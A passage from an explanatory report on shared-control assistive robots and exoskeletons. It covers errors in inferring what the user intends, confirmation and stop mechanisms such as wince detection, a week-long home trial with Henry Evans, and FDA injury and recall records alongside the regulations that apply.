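| Older method, Bayes' rule | 45.0% | 253 s |
| Casper | 88.9% | 219 s |

People failed half as often with Casper as with manual control. With the two older methods, they failed far more often than with manual control, even though both methods used Casper's model to choose the type of action and only had to guess the object. A robot that often guesses wrong can therefore make people fail more than they would without its help.

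Copies of a model are given the same images and have had the same training, so they can share a mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The agreement rule still helps, because removing it increased the share of wrong suggestions. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so the guesses have probably improved. However, better common sense also makes a model more likely to suggest the usual action. Someone who wants to move the pasta next to the laptop, perhaps to photograph the label, will first have to refuse a sensible suggestion.

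### Commands the user did not mean

All of these systems treat a command as a clue to the user's goal, and most also carry out the command, at least in part. Deepak Gopinath and Brenna Argall, who study shared control for assistive robots, ask first whether the command the machine received is the one the user meant to give. Someone using a breath-operated switch, for example, may blow too hard and send the wrong command.

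Bayes' rule works here too. Suppose the user has been steering towards a cup on the right, so the software gives a 90% chance that the next command they mean is "right" and 10% that it is "left". The switch then registers "left". If it registers the wrong command 20% of the time, the two explanations compare as follows:

meant "right": 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

meant "left": 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

So there is a 69% chance that the user meant "right". The robot could go right, go left as instructed, or wait for the next command. Going right would be wrong in nearly a third of such cases, and the arm would then do the opposite of what the user had correctly commanded, whereas waiting would delay the arm only for a moment.

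Researchers should measure the error rate for each user, which they could do by prompting the person to give each command many times and counting how often the switch registers it wrongly. Someone who blows reliably needs no correction, while someone whose breath weakens during the day might need more of it in the evening. "Stop" is the most important command and should be exempt from correction. Users seldom need it when everything is going well, so software that scores commands by how well they fit the current plan would tend to reject it.

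### Who moved the arm?

Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions the sense of agency. Shared control can weaken it, since the software may contribute more to a smooth reach than the user does. If the arm knocks over somebody else's glass, the user may not know whether they or the robot was at fault.

Belsare and colleagues asked participants how much in control they had felt. When participants put drinks on a shelf, the average rating was 6.2 out of 7 with the plain joystick and 4.6 with VOSA, although VOSA was faster. When they reached behind the two objects, the averages were 5.8 and 4.7. The published table doesn't mark either difference as statistically significant. Three of the 18 people preferred the plain joystick in every task, even when the robot's help worked almost perfectly. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* likewise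 reports that people wanted more control than fully automatic systems gave them, although those systems did the job better.

People with paralysis may judge this differently. The two implant users in Pittsburgh could tell when the robot was helping, but they never said that it interfered with what they wanted to do, and they found the tasks much easier. Help allowed the man to complete the block task, which he couldn't do without it, whereas a person who can already steer a joystick gives up some control for a bit of speed. This comparison includes only two implant users, and neither study measured the sense of agency directly.

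Designers also disagree about how visible the help should be. Downey and colleagues wanted it to be unobtrusive because users of some earlier systems had become frustrated when the robot obviously took over. But users can't correct a wrong guess early if they can't tell which goal the robot has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people used VOSA with displays or sounds that revealed its current guess without changing it. In the two-cup example, a light on the left cup after the second misread command would have warned the user before the hand moved far.

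### What confirmation and override can do

People who favour shared control can reply that the user needn't give up the final decision, because the robot can request confirmation before it acts and the user can interrupt it once it starts.

Asking the user to confirm the robot's guess works well if the answer is reliable. Suppose the robot guesses the right action 90% of the time and the decoder reads the user's "yes" or "no" correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of attempts that end in a wrong action falls from 10% to 1%, but the robot also cancels 9% of attempts in which its guess was right. With a decoder that is right only 70% of the time, wrong actions fall to 3%, and the robot cancels 27% of attempts in which its guess was right. Casper's users answered by pressing a key, which hardly ever fails. Someone who controls the robot by EEG would have to answer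 through the same noisy channel that made the guess necessary, unless they have a second signal such as a glance.

Asking the user every time would also be tiresome. The Pittsburgh system shows that a robot can give some help without asking, because lining up the hand with a block does no harm if the user can still withdraw and has to close the fingers themselves. The robot could ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as pouring.

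Users can override the copilot only if they have time to react. The veto in the hand exoskeleton worked because the hand closed slowly enough for the wearer to notice and look away. The UCLA arm began to grasp as soon as it crossed an invisible line, and its decoder needed up to a second of new EEG to detect a change of mind. By then the arm could already be lowering its gripper onto the wrong block. Pausing for two seconds before each grasp, with a light on the chosen block, would give the user a chance to steer away. Over four grasps, this would add eight seconds to a run that took the paralysed man six and a half minutes.

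## Robots used at home and the record of injuries

Most of the robots in the earlier sections were used in a laboratory or clinic, where a researcher could stop them. At home, people cough, chat and look out of the window while they use a robot, and some want it to touch their face. One detailed account of home use describes unintended movements and near-collisions. The recorded injuries are mostly broken bones and damaged skin. Hardly any entries indicate a misread command, but the records are not detailed enough to rule this out.

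### A week with a robot in the bedroom

*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes seven days in which Henry Evans, a 62-year-old man with quadriplegia, controlled a mobile robot in his home. A brainstem stroke left him unable to speak, but he can turn and nod his head and bend his left thumb just enough to click a mouse.

The robot has wheels, a gripper, and an arm that moves up and down and extends. A motion sensor on a chin strap measured the angle of Evans's head 20 times a second, and a laptop turned the angle into a speed. The robot stood still while his head was within 10 degrees of its starting position. Between 10 and 35 degrees, the speed rose steadily:

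speed = top speed × (angle − 10°) / 25°

The top driving speed was 0.3 metres a second, so tilting his head by 20 degrees moved the robot at 0.12.

Two head movements can't control every joint at once, so Evans used the mouse button to switch between modes. Nodding drove the robot forwards or backwards in one mode, raised or lowered the arm in another, and opened or closed the gripper in a third. Turning his head rotated the robot, extended the arm or turned the wrist, depending on the mode. In "idle" mode, his head movements had no effect on the robot.

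At first, Evans needed several clicks to put the robot in idle, and holding the button down switched an automatic grasping aid on or off. After two days, he suggested using the long press for idle instead. He often clenches his hand during a spasm or a cough, or when the robot does something he didn't intend. The change meant that a startled clench stopped the robot, whereas before it could have switched on more automation. For other users too, a physical reaction they already have when alarmed may make a good stop signal.

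Evans pulled down his blanket, wiped his face with a tissue, scratched an itch with a hairbrush, and worked the light switch and the blinds. He finished all 17 set tasks. The task he repeated every day took him 16 and a half minutes on the first day and just under nine on the last. Even then, he needed more than seven minutes to fetch a spoon and eat one spoonful of yogurt.

The grasping aid lined up the gripper with the nearest object, while Evans decided when to drive forward and extend the arm. He fetched a can in 3 minutes 18 seconds with the aid and 11 minutes without it. He apparently tried the aid first, so practice can't explain the difference. He said he still felt in control with the aid.

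### Two emergency stops

In four of the 17 tasks, a researcher had to intervene or restart the task. In one, the robot got stuck under the bed, and in another, the cord of the blinds slipped out of the gripper. In the other two, one of them during feeding, the robot nearly hit Evans. He became nervous and froze, and a researcher pressed the emergency stop.

Freezing is dangerous with this kind of control because a head that stays tilted keeps giving the same command, unlike a joystick that the user has let go of. It's unclear whether Evans could already stop the robot with a long press during the feeding incident, because a table in the paper dates the incident to the second day, before that change, while the appendix dates it to the third. No set task needed a reset after the third day, which Padmanabha and colleagues attribute to Evans learning to switch to idle instinctively.

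The robot also moved when Evans hadn't meant it to, sometimes because he had a spasm or looked around the room without switching to idle. In arm mode, turning his head by 35 degrees for one second would extend the arm by 13 centimetres. At other times the sensor's estimate drifted, probably because of magnetic interference. If it drifted by 15 degrees, the robot would drive at 6 centimetres a second while his head was level. He couldn't notice the drift until the robot moved.

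Padmanabha and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Evans's ratings are a poor substitute for a count, because he gave 5 out of 7 for "without any errors" to the feeding task that ended in an emergency stop. The researchers suggest that the software switch to idle when the head moves faster than in a normal command, and that the robot slow down near the body.

### Robots that feed people

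A feeding robot has to bring a utensil to the user's mouth, so a mistake can hurt or choke them. Grice, Lee and colleagues point out in *The Wouse* (2012) that the arm may also block the user's view of the screen, or hide their head from the camera that tracks it. Someone who normally stops the robot by voice may be unable to speak while eating.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that fed eight people with motor impairments in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure happened because a participant accidentally clicked the stop button. Evans also tested the robot at home, and it fed him successfully every time.

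This is a good result, because a false stop only delays a mouthful. But 100 attempts are about one day's eating for one person. If the robot made a dangerous mistake in 3% of attempts, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. At that rate, someone who ate 90 spoonfuls a day would experience nearly three dangerous mistakes daily.

Newer feeding robots are meant to work without commands from the user. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. The first, WAFFLE, uses glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone to detect chewing and talking, and it pauses the spoon until the user seems ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them tried it. Most of those who commented felt in control, but WAFFLE sometimes missed that a person was still chewing, or brought the next bite too early. Some participants felt they had to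 stay "unnaturally still". A few preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouth, because that gave them a clear way to command the robot.

The second robot, CRAFTT, monitors the user's face and head for signs of discomfort and adjusts how fast and how close it approaches. One of the 26 study participants, none of whom had a motor impairment, reported feeling able to stop it with their reactions. That impression could be risky because CRAFTT is designed to adjust its approach, not to serve as an emergency stop. Gupta and colleagues mention that designers can combine such a system with an explicit safety override.

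### Stopping the robot with a wince

People who can't reach an emergency stop button need another way to stop the robot. Grice and colleagues describe an older desk-mounted robot whose stop button an occupational therapist placed near the user's foot, chin, elbow or shoulder, depending on what they could move. Another robot stopped at the word "stop", at any loud noise, or when it pushed against something with more than about 2 kilograms of force. Both robots' working areas also overlapped little with the space the user occupied, which isn't possible for a robot that washes someone's face.

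Grice, Evans and their co-authors therefore built a detector that stops the robot when the user winces. People wince naturally when something hurts, and many people with quadriplegia can also do it on purpose. A sensor from an optical mouse, mounted inside safety glasses near the temple, measures how the skin moves. Software ignores very small movements and analyzes the last 250 milliseconds of data. A wince produces more skin movements than other expressions, and they are larger and more consistent in direction.

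Ten able-bodied people tested it by acting out a wince and eight other expressions and head movements, 30 times each. The sensor picked up enough movement to train the software for only three people. Software trained on these three people's combined data detected 81% of their winces but mistook 9% of their other actions for winces. Joy and disgust caused the most false alarms, probably because both raise the cheeks. If the other seven people's winces were counted as missed, the detection rate would drop to 24%.

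At a false alarm rate of 9%, someone who smiled, frowned or nodded 60 times in an hour would stop the robot five or six times by accident. If they also winced once to stop it, only about one stop in eight would be intentional. False stops could make the robot drop things, and users might eventually refuse to wear the detector. Grice and colleagues suggest a softer stop that doesn't cut power to the motors.

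In a second test, four people scraped pieces of tape off their faces by rubbing against a tool that a robot held. The detector raised no false alarms, even when they bumped the glasses. Each person winced deliberately at the end, and the detector missed two of the four winces.

Cameras have similar problems. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) describes software meant to detect a robot's mistakes from the user's facial reactions. It missed mistakes when people didn't react, and it gave constant false alarms with people who reacted to everything, mostly because the robot was new to them. Since a wince of pain comes after the robot has hurt someone, these detectors would be more useful as a backup to a deliberate stop signal.

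### Seventeen reports about exoskeletons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC)* page for powered leg exoskeletons lists 17 reports from 2021 to 2025, 12 of them from the last two years of that period. Each report has one or more codes for what went wrong with the device.

| Device problem | Reports |
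|---|---|
| No device or use problem identified | 7 |
| Insufficient information | 4 |
| Retraction problem | 2 |
| Fire | 2 |
| Battery problem | 2 |
| Incorrect control or treatment settings | 1 |
| Mechanical problem | 1 |
| Unstable | 1 |
| Device tipped over | 1 |
| Incorrect procedure | 1 |
| Unexpected therapeutic result | 1 |

Between six and nine of the reports involve a fracture, depending on how much the injury codes overlap. There is no device code for a misread command, a delay, poor fit or weak bones. The closest to a command error is "Incorrect control or treatment settings", but it more likely refers to a mistake by the person who set up the device. The codes therefore can't show how many injuries each cause produced.

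### What caused the fractures and falls

Descriptions of individual cases are more informative. He, Eguren and colleagues (2017) reviewed the early FDA reports and clinical studies in *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons*. Two later studies report more fractures. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* describes a randomized trial, and *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports a serious injury during early training. The review *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* gives details of the falls.

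| What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Six malfunctions of the Ekso exoskeleton, without injuries | Mechanical faults, such as a detached footplate |
| Fractures in both legs after a session in the Rex exoskeleton | Weak bones, a spasm, and braces that restricted the ankles |
| Hairline ankle fracture after using the ReWalk exoskeleton | Possibly poor alignment with the joints |
| Two fractures among veterans while first standing and stepping | Possibly heel fractures they already had |
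| Fractures of both heels after three sessions | Possibly weak bones and the force of each step |
| More than 13 falls in one study, all caught by a safety tether | Programming errors and faulty crutches |

All the fractures in the table probably involved weak bones, poor alignment or an existing injury. Paralysed legs lose bone density, so even an ordinary step can break a bone. In the veterans' trial, neither fracture involved a fall, and no others occurred after the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening. Serious medical events of all kinds were about as common among people who trained with the exoskeleton (15.4%) as in the comparison group (16.9%).

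Of the reported incidents, the falls come closest to harm caused by a misread command. A review by He and colleagues explains that an early version of the Ekso exoskeleton had contact sensors on the crutches to help trigger steps, which the manufacturer removed because they often malfunctioned. One participant fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches, which suggests that the exoskeleton stepped at the wrong moment or failed to step. But the *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, apparently describing the same three participants, reports that two fell while starting to walk with crutches and attributes only the third person's fall to programming errors. If so, the two reviews disagree about the causes.

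Skin damage is much more common than fractures. He et al. mention a ReWalk study in which five of ten participants had skin problems, and two had to leave because the problems kept returning. In *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, assessors attributed eight of 81 medical events to the exoskeleton. None of the 81 was serious, and there were no falls or fractures in 242 sessions. The motors may not be the cause of these problems, since a later trial of the same exoskeleton, *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, recorded 17 medical events in 100 sessions with the exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with unpowered leg braces.

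We can learn little about decoders from this record because few of the exoskeletons on the market use one. ReWalk users, for instance, give commands with a wireless device on the wrist. HAL, a Japanese exoskeleton, does use muscle signals to estimate what the wearer wants to do. A review of 140 HAL users with stroke or spinal cord injury, cited by He and colleagues, found no serious adverse events. But participants in one of the HAL studies, who stumbled from time to time, wore an overhead tether and had therapists standing by to support them.

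### Injuries from dials and joysticks

The clearest evidence that unintended movement injures people comes from ordinary wheelchair controls. The FDA's 2025 *Recall Alert* concerns a dial that controls a motor attached to a manual wheelchair. An intermittent electrical connection could make the motor start by itself or keep running after the user pressed the dial to stop it. By the end of July 2025, the manufacturer had reported two serious injuries.

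The FDA's *Electrical Wheelchair Component Correction* covers a group of joysticks with a software error that the manufacturer linked to one injury. The software should keep the chair from moving if the joystick isn't in its neutral position when the power is turned on. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall IDMARLITER* (2025), variations in timing between software tasks could cause the software to skip this check. The FDA placed both recalls in its most serious category, but the joysticks' manufacturer told customers to install the correction at the next annual service.

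Neither device relied on a decoder to infer its user's intent. A brain-controlled wheelchair could have the same faults, and its decoder would add errors.

The records on robot arms and prostheses are less informative. The FDA's *TPLC* page for multi-joint powered arm prostheses controlled by muscle signals lists no injury reports or recalls, perhaps because few people use them. RecallCheck's *KINOVA Jaco assistive robot* reproduces the record of a 2024 recall of 949 wheelchair-mounted robot arms because of a fire hazard.

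### Why unintended movements go unreported

*Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that US law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report serious device problems. For patients and health professionals, reporting is voluntary. Someone whose robot arm knocks over a glass at home will probably not report it. The prosthetic hands that Chadwell and colleagues tested often opened or closed by themselves, and few users would report a movement like that.

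The FDA's database also can't provide injury rates, because the reports don't include how many people use the devices or for how many hours. The recent rise in exoskeleton reports could mean that the devices have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that clinics have become better at reporting.

Published studies have gaps too. Only 36 of the 87 exoskeleton studies in the systematic review gave any information about adverse effects. The study that counted 81 medical events put device problems without a medical consequence in a separate category, so its count would exclude a false step that hurt nobody.

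When someone does report an accident, the cause can be hard to establish. If an exoskeleton takes a step and its wearer falls, the device's log may show that the decoder detected a command, but not whether the wearer intended one. The report might then list a fracture and an unstable device. The record also depends on how the cause is categorized. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) concerns an exoskeleton that could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall. The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", and the manufacturer told operators to keep at least one hand on the handles.

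### What the rules require

US rules for powered exoskeletons address unintended movement. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists nine risks that the FDA has identified, including falls, skin damage, and malfunctions that make the device stop or move unexpectedly. Manufacturers must test the software and analyze its hazards. According to the FDA's *K250904* (2025), a clearance letter for the Atalante X, they must also report adverse events in clinical tests and describe the test conditions, such as the terrain and how much supervision users had.

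The FDA cleared ReWalk and Indego for use only with a specially trained companion, and Ekso only in rehabilitation institutions under a physical therapist's supervision, according to He and colleagues. The FDA also ordered ReWalk's manufacturer to study falls after the device went on sale, and sent it a warning letter when it failed to do so. The company announced the study in August 2016, two years after the device's approval.

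Under the 2014 rule for multi-joint powered arms, the instructions must explain every control, mode and safety feature, and the labelling must summarize the tests (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.890.3450*). Simpler powered hands, wrists and elbows are in the lowest risk class, and manufacturers can sell them without notifying the FDA first (eCFR, *§ 890.3420 External limb prosthetic component*).

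Neither the exoskeleton rule nor the multi-joint arm rule sets a maximum delay or a maximum rate of false activations. ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risk management, describes how manufacturers should evaluate, reduce and document risks, but manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

A single limit on delay would make little sense for all assistive robots, because a wheelchair travels much farther than a slow arm in the same time. Regulators could instead test how far a device moves after the user decides to stop it, with people who have the disabilities it is meant for.
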